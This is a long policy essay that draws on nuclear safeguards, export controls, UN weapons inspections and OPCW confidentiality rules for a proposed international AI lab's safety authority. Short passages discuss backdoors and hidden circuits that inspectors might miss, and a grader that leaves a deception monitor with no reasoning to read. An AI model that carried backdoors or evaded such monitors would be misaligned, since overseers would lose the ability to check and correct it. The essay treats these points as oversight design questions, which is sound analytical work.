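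The project ended in early 1983 with an approach called limited-frequency unannounced access. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the notice period and the number of visits. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* describes the measurement.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Notice | Access to the cascade halls within two hours |
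| Visits inside the halls | 4 to 12 a year at plants up to a set size |
| Visits outside the halls | 12 to 15 a year, to check records and measure uranium |
| Main measurement | A yes-or-no test of whether the product gas is below 20% |
| Routes and covers | Arranged for each plant, in documents that are generally confidential |
| States bound | All holders of the technology, on equal terms |

Two hours is very short by the IAEA's usual standards. Its model agreement, as quoted in slides by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), requires at least 24 hours' notice for some routine inspections and a week for others. The two-hour delay gave an operator time to cover sensitive equipment but probably too little to convert a cascade back from making weapons-grade uranium.

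For the yes-or-no test, a detector outside a pipe measures gamma rays from uranium-235, and inspectors compare the reading with the amount of uranium in the gas. They don't need to know the rotor's material or speed. They can also learn a lot by looking around. The Oak Ridge manual says a finished hall normally contains no uranium cylinders or portable feeding carts, and that someone could use such carts to run one cascade separately from the rest of the plant. An inspector who saw a cart would have reason to ask about it.

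### What the agreement could not detect

The IAEA's goal was to detect, within a month and with high confidence, the production of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. If an operator spends $T$ days out of $T_0$ on undeclared work, the chance that at least one of $r$ random visits falls on those days is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^r$$

For work that lasts one month in a year, four visits give a 29% chance of detection and twelve give 65%. The true chance may be higher, because altered pipes and traces of enriched uranium can remain after the work stops. Inspectors began sampling such traces in the 1990s. Even so, four visits a year seem too few to meet the goal on their own.

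A larger gap in the 1983 approach was that an operator could secretly bring in extra uranium, enrich it to the level permitted for ordinary reactor fuel and take it to a hidden plant for further enrichment. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) estimates that enriching 3.5% uranium to 90% takes only about a third of the work required from natural uranium, so the hidden plant could be small. The approach probably left this gap because West Germany and Japan had disputed whether inspectors should look for undeclared material or activities at all.

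According to Boyer, Gordon and Jo, the IAEA still had no way of detecting this extra production in 2006, although it was visiting centrifuge plants 17 to 21 times a year. They calculated that an operator who had hidden a fifth of a plant's capacity would need 19 days to make a significant quantity, and that 13 random inspections a year would give about a 50% chance of catching the work in progress. In a later design guide, the IAEA acknowledges weaknesses in the 1983 approach and says plants may be able to produce a dangerous quantity faster than people once assumed.

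The 2006 proposal relies on a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each day's work before knowing whether inspectors will come. The operator then keeps each cylinder on site for a fixed time so that inspectors can compare it with the record. The holding time would be 32 days with 6 random visits a year, or 14 days with 14 visits. IAEA inspectors later tried the approach successfully at a plant in Gronau, Germany.

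A joint lab could use the mailbox for checkpoints. Management would record new checkpoints in it each day and keep them for an agreed period, and the safety authority would visit at random times to check a sample. Storing checkpoints is easier than holding back uranium that customers are waiting for, so the lab could accept longer holding times, which would let the authority make fewer visits.

The two-hour delay would need more changes, because an engineer can delete files in minutes. The 2006 proposal includes cameras that would turn on when the IAEA announced an inspection and record anyone removing cylinders before the inspectors arrived. A safety authority could similarly block deletions as soon as it announced a visit, then give a member state time to hide its secret code.

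In return for these limits, the states let inspectors into rooms they had kept closed. Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues say the IAEA was still largely using the same terms in 2009. The agreement was a considerable achievement, but it protected the operators' secrets partly by leaving out some forms of cheating. A joint lab should not assume that a settlement acceptable to every member covers every danger.

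### Secrecy among the Urenco partners

The plant at Almelo belonged to Urenco, the enrichment company that the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands set up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. Urenco is a useful precedent for a joint lab because its founders shared a secret technology with one another while hiding it from everyone else. A Joint Committee of the three governments, which decides unanimously, oversees exports of the technology and common arrangements for classification and security.

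Inspection of the centrifuge plant at Almelo was harder to negotiate because several countries' secrets were at stake. The Dutch controlled the site, but opening its halls could also expose British and German technology. Walker concludes that the partnership between the three countries arguably slowed an inspection agreement for the plant, but was still worth having because multinational control itself made the spread of nuclear weapons less likely.

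Originator control is stricter than ordinary classification. Each document is marked with the supplier of the secret, and a recipient needs that supplier's permission to pass it on, even to a colleague with a high security clearance. The restriction normally also covers summaries and reports that reveal the secret. This encourages governments to share, because a partner can't later pass their information to someone they distrust.

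A trained model fits this rule badly because it can contain something from every contributor. Suppose nine states each contribute a secret method, and each has a 90% chance of approving an inspector's request in time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all nine approve is only 39%. The treaty could solve this by making vetted inspectors permanent recipients of anything a member contributes, while letting the contributor decide who else could see it.

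Urenco also supplied countries outside the original partnership. Its manufacturing venture provided centrifuges for plants in France and the United States as sealed units, which the operators can run but not open to study the design. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting countries coordinate their licensing rules, has since asked suppliers to seek terms that prevent buyers from copying enrichment plants. Its guidelines still allow suppliers to share the information regulators need to keep a plant safe.

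Sealed supply suits centrifuges because operators rarely need to open one. The Oak Ridge manual says that workers may crimp the pipes of a failed machine and leave it in place. An AI lab can't treat a training algorithm this way. If a model starts behaving strangely, engineers have to find the component that caused it, which they may be unable to do if one component is a sealed program.

### What A. Q. Khan took

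People who argue for dividing secrets into compartments usually cite the best-known leak from Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a subcontractor in Amsterdam in 1972. In late 1974 he spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German design documents for an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with knowledge of centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that supplied parts. Pakistan built its enrichment program on this information, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

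Khan would have had much less to take if he had seen only what his job as a metallurgist required. Rules already limited his access, but his employer and the plant got around them because they needed a translator. The case is therefore better evidence for enforcing access rules than for writing stricter ones. A joint lab would face similar pressure whenever a deadline depended on one person who lacked the right clearance.

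Like the known leaks from AI companies, Khan's leak is weak evidence for keeping inspectors out, because he was a contractor's employee. The partners might have stopped him sooner if they had listened to staff. Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan, reported his suspicions and later lost his job.

The argument for compartments may be stronger for AI. Pakistan still needed years and parts from many suppliers to use the designs, but a rival lab that already had enough chips might be able to use a stolen training method within weeks.

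### Checking a contribution without opening it

Managed access means arranging an inspection so that inspectors can check a claim while certain secrets stay hidden. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ways a state can do this, such as removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers or restricting sample analysis to whether banned chemicals are present. A state that denies full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. The IAEA's stronger inspection agreements also allow managed access, and the preamble to the British agreement (UK government, 2024) requires precautions to protect industrial secrets.

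A joint lab could use most of these methods, but they would answer only some of the authority's questions.

| Secret contribution | What the authority can check from outside | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm in a sealed program | Computing used, connections to other machines, skills of the resulting checkpoints | Code that teaches the model to misbehave in rare situations |
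| Chips | Number, power use, whether sample calculations match those on other chips | A hidden circuit that can leak weights or stop work on command |
| Training data | Known test questions, differences from a model trained without the data | A backdoor whose trigger nobody knows |
| Dangerous-skill test based on weapons intelligence | Whether scores are repeatable, whether a model known to have the skill fails the safety test | Whether the questions measure what a weapon-maker needs |

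Claims about quantities are easiest to check, since computing and power use leave traces outside the sealed component. The authority can also check whether a model has a particular skill if it has full access to the finished checkpoint. It can't rule out that a secret algorithm has harmful effects its tests missed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. A contributor could similarly divide its code into 200 files and let inspectors read 20 at random. Like rerunning random segments of a training run, this is a good way to find widespread problems. But if the contributor hid a backdoor in a single file, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of reading that file.

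The authority could also train two small models, one with the secret component and one without, and compare them. This would show, for example, whether the component made the model more deceptive, without revealing how the component worked. But a large model may develop behavior that a small one doesn't, and repeating a frontier run without the component would often cost too much.

The centrifuge inspectors had an easier task than an AI safety authority has, because they mainly needed to know the concentration of uranium-235, which they could measure through a pipe and compare with an agreed limit of 20%. There is no comparable instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. The inspectors could also test the gas without knowing whether the rotor design was safe, whereas at a joint AI lab the secret contribution may be what makes the model dangerous.

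### Need-to-know and hazards between compartments

States have good reasons to insist on need-to-know, the rule that people see only the secrets their work requires. A government can't take back an algorithm once a foreign engineer has understood it. A partner country might leave the project and use the algorithm alone, or it might elect a hostile government. If members can't protect their best work, they may contribute only older methods and keep the rest in national labs, where the safety authority would see none of it.

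The safety argument against strict compartments is that components that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose one state supplies a grader that rewards a model for solving problems with very little written reasoning, and another supplies a monitor that detects deception by reading that reasoning. Each works as described, but training with the grader gradually leaves the monitor with nothing to read. Engineers who know only one component would have no reason to expect this. Nine secret contributions make 36 pairs to consider, and problems can also involve three or more components.

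An enrichment plant came close to this kind of accident during the Second World War. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. Scientists at Los Alamos knew this, but secrecy rules had kept them from telling the plant. After one of them noticed the danger on a visit, Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for safety there unless the plant's staff were told. The Army agreed, and the plant's engineers changed how they handled the uranium.

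The workers at Oak Ridge needed to know how uranium behaves in water, and they could learn that without seeing the design of the bomb. A joint lab could apply the same distinction by requiring each contributor to disclose how its component might affect other parts of the training run. For instance, whoever contributed the grader would have to say that it discouraged written reasoning, but could keep the scoring formula secret.

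Such disclosures depend on the contributor recognizing the danger, and in the Oak Ridge case only a visitor from another compartment noticed it. The safety authority should therefore let a small team examine every contribution in full. The team would be a prime target for foreign intelligence services, since a single spy on it could learn more than Khan did. To limit the damage a spy could do, team members could start with the disclosures and open the underlying code only when two components might interact or a test produced an alarming result.

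Some governments would probably still refuse. The lab could accept a sealed contribution from them if the authority could test all the relevant safety claims from outside. If a claim depended on how the secret component worked, the lab should leave that component out of the run.

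## Export rules and safety reviews on the International Space Station

A government can agree to let vetted inspectors see a secret while its laws still forbid engineers to show it to them. The partners in the International Space Station had this problem in the 2000s. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries built the station together, so each partner's astronauts depended on equipment that other partners had designed.

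### The task force's warning

Congress called for a review of the station's safety in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005. The resulting International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force had to find weaknesses that could destroy the station, harm its crew or force the partners to abandon it early, according to SpaceRef's *Final Report of the International Space Station Independent Safety Task Force* (2007). The task force reported to NASA, Congress and the public in February 2007.

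One danger the task force identified was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), US State Department rules that restrict what Americans can tell foreigners about weapons and some space technology. Private companies operated NASA's parts of the station, and the rules made it hard for them to discuss technical data with the other partners. FlightGlobal's *Report recommends that NASA be exempt from ITAR* quotes the task force as calling the restrictions "a threat to the safe and successful integration and operation of the station".

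The pressing example was the Automated Transfer Vehicle, a European cargo ship due to make its first flight and dock with the station automatically. NASA's contractors had to work with the Europeans to prepare for its arrival. SpaceNews reported that the task force asked the State Department for an exemption by summer 2007 that would let the contractors deal directly with foreign partners and those partners' contractors.

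The 1998 treaty between the station's partners does not override the export rules. Article 19 requires partners to share technical data only if both sides consider it necessary and sharing it would not break national law. A supplier can therefore refuse on either ground. If it does share the data, it can mark it as proprietary and restrict how the recipient uses it.

The task force later presented its recommendations to a congressional subcommittee. The cargo ship flew in March 2008 and docked safely. One safe docking doesn't show that the restrictions were harmless, but the task force had warned of a danger without tracing any accident to them.

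An exemption for the station was unusually easy to justify. A Boeing manager quoted in a FlightGlobal editorial had called ITAR irrelevant because the station's technology was 20 years old. A frontier lab's training methods might be months old, so its host country would have a much better reason to refuse an exemption. The task force's point about contractors applies directly, though. Under Forethought's plan, private companies would develop the model, so the people who best understood a training run would be company engineers, and the law might restrict their conversations with foreign inspectors.

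### How the deemed-export rule works

A different set of US rules, the Export Administration Regulations, would probably matter more to an AI lab. They cover civilian technology with possible military uses, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them. Under these rules, showing such technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

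The rule covers "technology" and source code. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a design document or an engineer's explanation of a method. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13* shows that the rule excludes object code, the form that machines run, but encryption software has its own provisions. Published information is generally outside the regulations, so anyone can discuss a public research paper.

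The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* defines the "release" that counts as an export. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals it, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. Reading code on a screen is a release even if the reader takes no notes, but walking past a locked server is not. People also need authorization to use a password or similar "access information" to release controlled material to themselves, so the rule covers an inspector who opens a controlled file with her own login.

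*15 C.F.R. § 734.13* determines nationality by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An inspector born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would count as Canadian. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or to certain protected people, such as refugees (University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*). That would help an engineer who had settled in California, but probably not an official a foreign government had lent to the lab for three years.

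To find out whether a release needs a license, the lab has to work out how the regulations classify the material, and then whether sending it to the person's country would require one. The lab also needs a license for some military uses and users, even if the material is otherwise unrestricted. Commerce can notify a company in writing that a particular item now needs a license.

### A German inspector at a joint lab in Virginia

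Suppose a German citizen works for the safety authority of a joint lab in Virginia. She has no US residency, but the lab's governing council has cleared her to see everything. After an alarming test result, she examines the training run.

| What she does | Is it a release? | What determines whether she needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the training code on a lab terminal | Yes, if the code is subject to the regulations | How the rules classify the code for Germany |
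| Asks an engineer how the training method works | Yes, if the answer reveals controlled technology | How the rules classify the method for Germany |
| Runs a compiled test program | Usually not, because it is object code | Whether the program's output reveals controlled technology |
| Opens a file of model weights | Unclear | Whether weights count as technology, and whether Commerce has sent the lab a letter about them |
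| Sends questions to the model | Not under Commerce's older advice, but its June 2026 letter treated this as a release | Whether such a letter covers the model |

She might not need a license, since Germany is a close ally and much ordinary training code is not under special export controls. But the lab's lawyers would have to establish that first. If they were unsure about the weights, the cautious course would be to ask the Commerce Department and keep her out until it replied. The authority could lose several weeks of a 90-day run even though no one had refused it access.

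Her nationality would also affect how the authority assigned its staff. If an American inspector could open the file at once, her colleagues would be tempted to give him the urgent cases. The other member states would then depend on an American's account of a lab in the United States.

The lab could do most of this legal work before training began. It could classify its code, data and weights, check them against every inspector's nationality, and apply for any licenses it needed. New material would still appear during the run, so the authority would need a lawyer who could classify it within hours.

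### Controls on model weights since 2025

For a time, US rules explicitly classed some model weights as controlled technology. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it covered the weights of models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, including any later fine-tuning. It exempted published weights and the weights of unpublished models trained with less computation than the most powerful published model. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not think any existing model met the threshold yet.

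A threshold based on computation would have been awkward for a safety authority. The example cluster of 100,000 accelerators would reach $10^{26}$ operations after about 29 days. The rule would not have covered checkpoints from the first four weeks, but a foreign inspector might have needed a license for every later checkpoint, when the model was more capable and inspection was more urgent. The rule exempted some permanent employees, which might have covered the authority's own inspectors but not an outside specialist hired for a month.

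According to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025), the rule could also cover a model that foreigners had trained entirely abroad, if they had used advanced chips subject to US controls. Most frontier models depend on such chips.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it. That document states that the government had never enforced the rule. It removed both the control on weights and the provision that extended the control to models trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

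At the end of 2026, no standing category in the regulations named model weights. A joint lab could still face restrictions, because Commerce had restricted two models in June without using such a category.

### How Europe's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos

Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organizations because it was so good at finding security flaws. The EU wanted its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to be one of them. On 2 June, Anthropic confirmed that ENISA would join about 150 new organizations in some 15 countries, CPO Magazine reported.

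Ten days later, Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, a related model for the general public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order applied to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

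| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic confirmed ENISA's place in its testing program | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The order cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic then shut out all users | Commerce Department, then Anthropic |
| 26 June | Commerce exempted some trusted partners and their foreign staff, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 | Commerce Department |
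| 30 June | Commerce lifted the order | Commerce Department |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission |

Accounts differ on how much access ENISA had in June and when it regained access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that Europe received access, lost it and regained it on 1 July. But Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of negotiation over the type and scope of ENISA's access, which the order made harder. ENISA may have lost a promised place before it had done much testing. The September date is more reliable than 1 July because a Commission spokesman confirmed it.

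The American order can explain only part of the delay. In late July, after the Commerce Department had lifted the order, Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Even in September, ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two earlier users, Dragos and Cisco, kept their access to a preview version.

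Commerce acted because it believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the letter contained no details, that officials had described only a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. The other members of a joint lab would likewise have been unable to tell whether their host was responding to a real danger or using one as an excuse.

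The legal basis was also doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Commerce relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But Commerce lifted the order within three weeks, and courts rarely rule that quickly.

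For a safety authority, the most worrying detail is that the order covered Anthropic's own staff, who waited two weeks for an exemption. If a host sent the same letter to a joint lab, the host's own citizens could continue a training run while most of the inspectors could not look at it. The host might not intend this, since officials worried about foreign spies may not think about foreign inspectors.

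### Why immunity does not make a release lawful

Diplomatic immunity would not solve the problem for a joint lab. The German inspector might well be immune from the host's courts, as UN officials generally are, but immunity doesn't change what the law allows. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires people with immunity to respect the law of the country they are in.

It also doesn't protect the engineer who opens the file. She may work for an American contractor and have no immunity, and a willful breach of US export law can carry up to 20 years in prison. An engineer who believes she is risking prison will refuse to open it, much as the FBI kept withholding records it thought the law protected. The companies that supply the lab with chips and software would be legally exposed in the same way.

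The export regulations don't exempt diplomats. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts the transfer of certain encryption software to a foreign embassy in the United States as an export. The host country could also respond without going to court, by expelling the inspector or withdrawing a contractor's licenses.

### Ways to authorize access

Some of the possible remedies would authorize a release, while others would only make it harder for the host to enforce a ban.

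| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters agreement | Secure visas, immunity and protection for the lab's premises and files | Doesn't authorize a release unless it says so |
| Standing license | Approve all vetted inspectors for listed material in advance | The host can suspend it |
| Treaty exemption | Take the authority's access outside the members' export controls | Slow to negotiate, and needs matching national laws |
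| Clearance by nationality | Admit inspectors from approved countries without separate licenses | Shuts out some members |
| Computers in several states | Prevent one host from locking up all the evidence | US law can follow American chips and technology abroad |

A headquarters agreement is a treaty between an international organization and its host. It usually covers things like taxes, visas and whether police can enter the building. The lab could add a clause under which showing material to the safety authority on the premises does not count as an export. The clause would need to cover contractors as well, because they were the ones the space station rules restricted.

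A standing license would be quicker, since Commerce could grant it without new legislation. The exemption of 26 June shows that the department can approve a group of organizations and their foreign employees. But TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that when Commerce lifted the June order, it reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed. An authority that relied on such a license might hesitate to halt a training run that its host wanted to finish.

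The treaty exemption is the strongest remedy because it obliges the host to grant access. The founding treaty could allow the authority's inspectors, whatever their nationality, to receive anything the lab holds, and require members to change their export laws before the first training run. The changes to national law matter because American courts don't enforce every treaty directly, and Congress can override a treaty with a later statute. The exemption should cover only inspection, so that an inspector who took the training code home would still be breaking the law.

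Clearance by nationality fits how the deemed-export rule already works. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. But a list of approved countries would allow only some of the authority's inspectors to see everything. It would also have been useless in June, when the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

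Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose spreading the computers across several states. If one host shut the authority's inspectors out, they could still study copies of the logs and checkpoints in another country. The lab might keep full weights at only two sites, and logs at all of them, to limit the risk of theft. Each host would also apply its own export law, and a permit from one wouldn't bind the others.

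Moving abroad wouldn't necessarily free the lab from American rules either. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a country like Singapore as a neutral site, but the November 2026 regulation requires a license to send advanced chips there unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. It also restricts data centers anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and linked sites count as one. A joint lab with China as a member could reach that limit with a tiny part of its cluster if Chinese companies were among the users.

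The founders could seek a treaty exemption and use a standing license until the exemption took effect. They could also keep copies of the records abroad in case the host broke its promise. If a host's order still shut the authority out, the lab should have to pause the run, as it would when a member state withholds evidence. This would let the host stop any run on its territory by issuing such an order, but a host government can already do that if it can cut the building's power.

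## What UN weapons inspectors in Iraq told their own governments

Export controls exist partly because a foreign inspector might take home what she learns. Governments had good reason to worry about this in the 1990s, when recordings that UN weapons inspectors made inside Iraq reached the intelligence services of states that supported the inspections.

### UNSCOM's access and its dependence on governments

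After the Gulf War, UN Security Council resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Iraq accepted these terms as part of the ceasefire.

The resolution and later decisions allowed the inspectors to enter any site without notice, read records, question officials, take samples and fly their own aircraft over the country. According to the United Nations (2000), the Council stressed the right to "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access".

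Iraq hid weapons programs, and UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own to find them, so it relied on national agencies for leads. Governments also lent it most of its staff and continued to pay them. These experts knew what a weapons program looked like, but many of them would later return to those governments.

### What the United States got from the inspections

On 6 January 1999, two American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq. Gellman (1999) wrote in the Washington Post that the inspectors had helped the US government listen to some of the Iraqi government's most sensitive communications. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) described an operation that tracked the movements of Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein.

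*U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) explains how some of the eavesdropping worked. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up Iraqi radio traffic. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this arrangement, and it helped them discover how Iraq was hiding weapons.

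A later report by Gellman described a separate American operation that used UNSCOM's remote camera system as cover.

CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* relays the Post's claim that UNSCOM neither knew of this operation nor benefited from it. The US government confirmed parts of the story. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials admitted receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspections.

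| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The United States received intelligence through the inspections | US officials acknowledged it | Documented |
| Inspectors' scanners recorded Iraqi radio traffic | Unnamed US and UN officials described it to Lippman and Gellman | Well supported |
| The United States spied through the camera system without telling UNSCOM | Unnamed officials and documents; the White House would not discuss what UNSCOM knew | Alleged |
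| UNSCOM and Washington worked together to overthrow Saddam Hussein | US officials denied it, and Lynch found the purpose unclear | Unproven |

UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, denied that his team had facilitated spying, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). His denial is hard to reconcile with the scanner recordings, but the disagreement may be partly about what counts as spying. The security forces that hid weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so a recording that helped an inspector find a document could also help a foreign government find him. A joint lab would have the same problem with its test results. A record of how a model broke into a computer is evidence for a halt, but it could also teach a government's hackers how to do it.

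The inspections had already stopped when the spying reports came out. In December 1998, Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing his teams. The inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors return. But the spying reports made it much harder to revive UNSCOM, whose credibility they may have "fatally undermined", in the words of the Arms Control Association. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999.

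### What UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), inherited its access rights. But UNMOVIC's head, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, changed who employed the inspectors and how they dealt with intelligence agencies.

Most staff became UN employees, as a UN panel had recommended in 1999. Specialists who joined for a single inspection also received UN contracts. Governments could still lend experts free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that he also dropped the post of deputy chairman, which an American had always held.

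Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence, but the plan stated that the flow "must be one-way only". Only Blix and one office received it, and the official in charge of that office could share sensitive material only with people Blix named.

This rule had a gap, because inspectors could still ask the agencies for clarification and tell them what kind of information would be useful. If an inspector asked for satellite photographs of one factory, the agency would learn that UNMOVIC was interested in that factory, and perhaps when it planned to visit. A joint lab's safety authority could disguise its interest by asking about several sites or people at once.

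UNMOVIC also lost experience because of the reforms. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to apply for the new jobs. Paying inspectors a UN salary could not guarantee their loyalty, since they might still hope for a government job later. In February 2003, Blix showed some independence from Washington by publicly questioning part of the American evidence against Iraq. But what he told the Council can't show what individual inspectors told their governments in private.

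### Private interviews with Iraqi scientists

UNMOVIC planned to interview Iraqi officials. In November 2002, resolution 1441 strengthened its right to do so. The resolution let inspectors choose where to hold an interview, exclude Iraqi observers, and take witnesses and their families abroad.

Many Iraqi scientists insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on recording the interview. By early March 2003, only a minority of the scientists UNMOVIC had asked had agreed to be interviewed without either. A recording could protect a scientist by proving to her government that she had revealed nothing, since officials might assume that anyone who agreed to speak alone had something to reveal.

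Even interviews without an observer gave scientists only limited privacy, because the government could find out who had attended, question them afterward and threaten their relatives. Interviews abroad might have removed some of this pressure, but only if scientists could take with them everyone the government might punish. The inspectors were still planning such interviews when they left Iraq in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion.

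Searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, so many scientists who had denied that Iraq had any were probably telling the truth. But their denials were weak evidence when an official was listening. An engineer on loan to a joint lab could face similar pressure from her home government. The lab could require her to answer questions, as the UN requires of its staff, but the safety authority should give little weight to any reassurance she offers in front of her government's representative.

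### What inspectors promise not to tell

Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from seeking or receiving instructions from any government, and bars member states from trying to influence them. It doesn't cover every leak, because an inspector who calls her foreign ministry on her own initiative has not received any instructions. The UN therefore needs separate confidentiality rules.

Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute bars staff both from taking outside instructions and from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. The secrecy duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so it does not stop an inspector from reporting a violation to her superiors.

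The Chemical Weapons Convention is more explicit about disclosure to governments. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids them to pass what they learn about a member state to "any State, organization or person" outside the organisation's secretariat. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, but the annex's general ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date.

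The OPCW's (2019) policy for enforcing these duties defines a breach as any unauthorized disclosure, "regardless of the intention or the consequences", so an inspector can't defend a leak by saying she meant to prevent a disaster.

The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach, or if known facts give reasonable grounds to suspect one. If he finds a prima facie case against a serving official, he can suspend her or cut off her access to files during the investigation. Staff must cooperate, but investigators may not use coercion. The people directly involved receive a full report, and any member state can ask for a version without the secrets. If the investigation takes more than three months, the Director-General should report on its progress.

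Once an official has gone home, the OPCW has fewer ways to punish her.

| Sanction on a former official | Who can impose it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Written censure | Director-General | Mostly affects her reputation |
| Ban on working for the OPCW again | Director-General | Matters little if she has another career |
| Loss of money or other benefits | Director-General | Works only if the OPCW still owes her something |
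| Prosecution | A member state, after the Director-General waives any immunity | Needs a serious breach, actual damage and a willing government |

The last limit is the most important here, because a government that received secrets from its own inspector would have little reason to prosecute her. Under the policy, member states are to take legal action "to the extent possible", so they could easily do nothing. If the state itself appears responsible, the Director-General can take the matter to the OPCW's Executive Council. Disputes between a state and the organization can go to a 20-member Confidentiality Commission, which tries mediation first.

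A joint lab's treaty could make such leaks a crime in every member state and let the host country prosecute if the inspector's own country refused. If only the inspector could be punished, she would bear all the risk while her government kept the information, so the treaty could also penalize the government that received the secret, for example by suspending its right to nominate inspectors.

### The dispute over Douma

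The OPCW used this procedure after a dispute about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in April 2018. Brendan Whelan, a member of the investigating team, helped draft its interim report and left the organization that August. The final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

Whelan (2026) says he wrote to the Director-General to object that the report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He says the reply came in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In May, a website had published an unauthorized study by another inspector that contradicted the official findings about two gas cylinders.

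The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that both men had committed serious breaches by sharing secret information with people who had no need to know it. It did not find enough evidence that either had sent the study to the website. Both had refused to cooperate. Whelan says the Director-General then barred him for life from working at the OPCW.

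Whelan challenged the sanction at the International Labour Organization's tribunal, where he sought €350,000 and won €20,000. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post highly critical of him, explains that the case concerned the OPCW's disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma.

The OPCW's strongest argument is that Whelan had not seen most of the evidence. The team did most of its analysis after he left, and a later OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian air force for the attack. Al-Bab also points to a Russian letter that made very similar points to the leaked study before the study became public. This suggests, but does not prove, that Russia, Syria's ally, had seen the study early.

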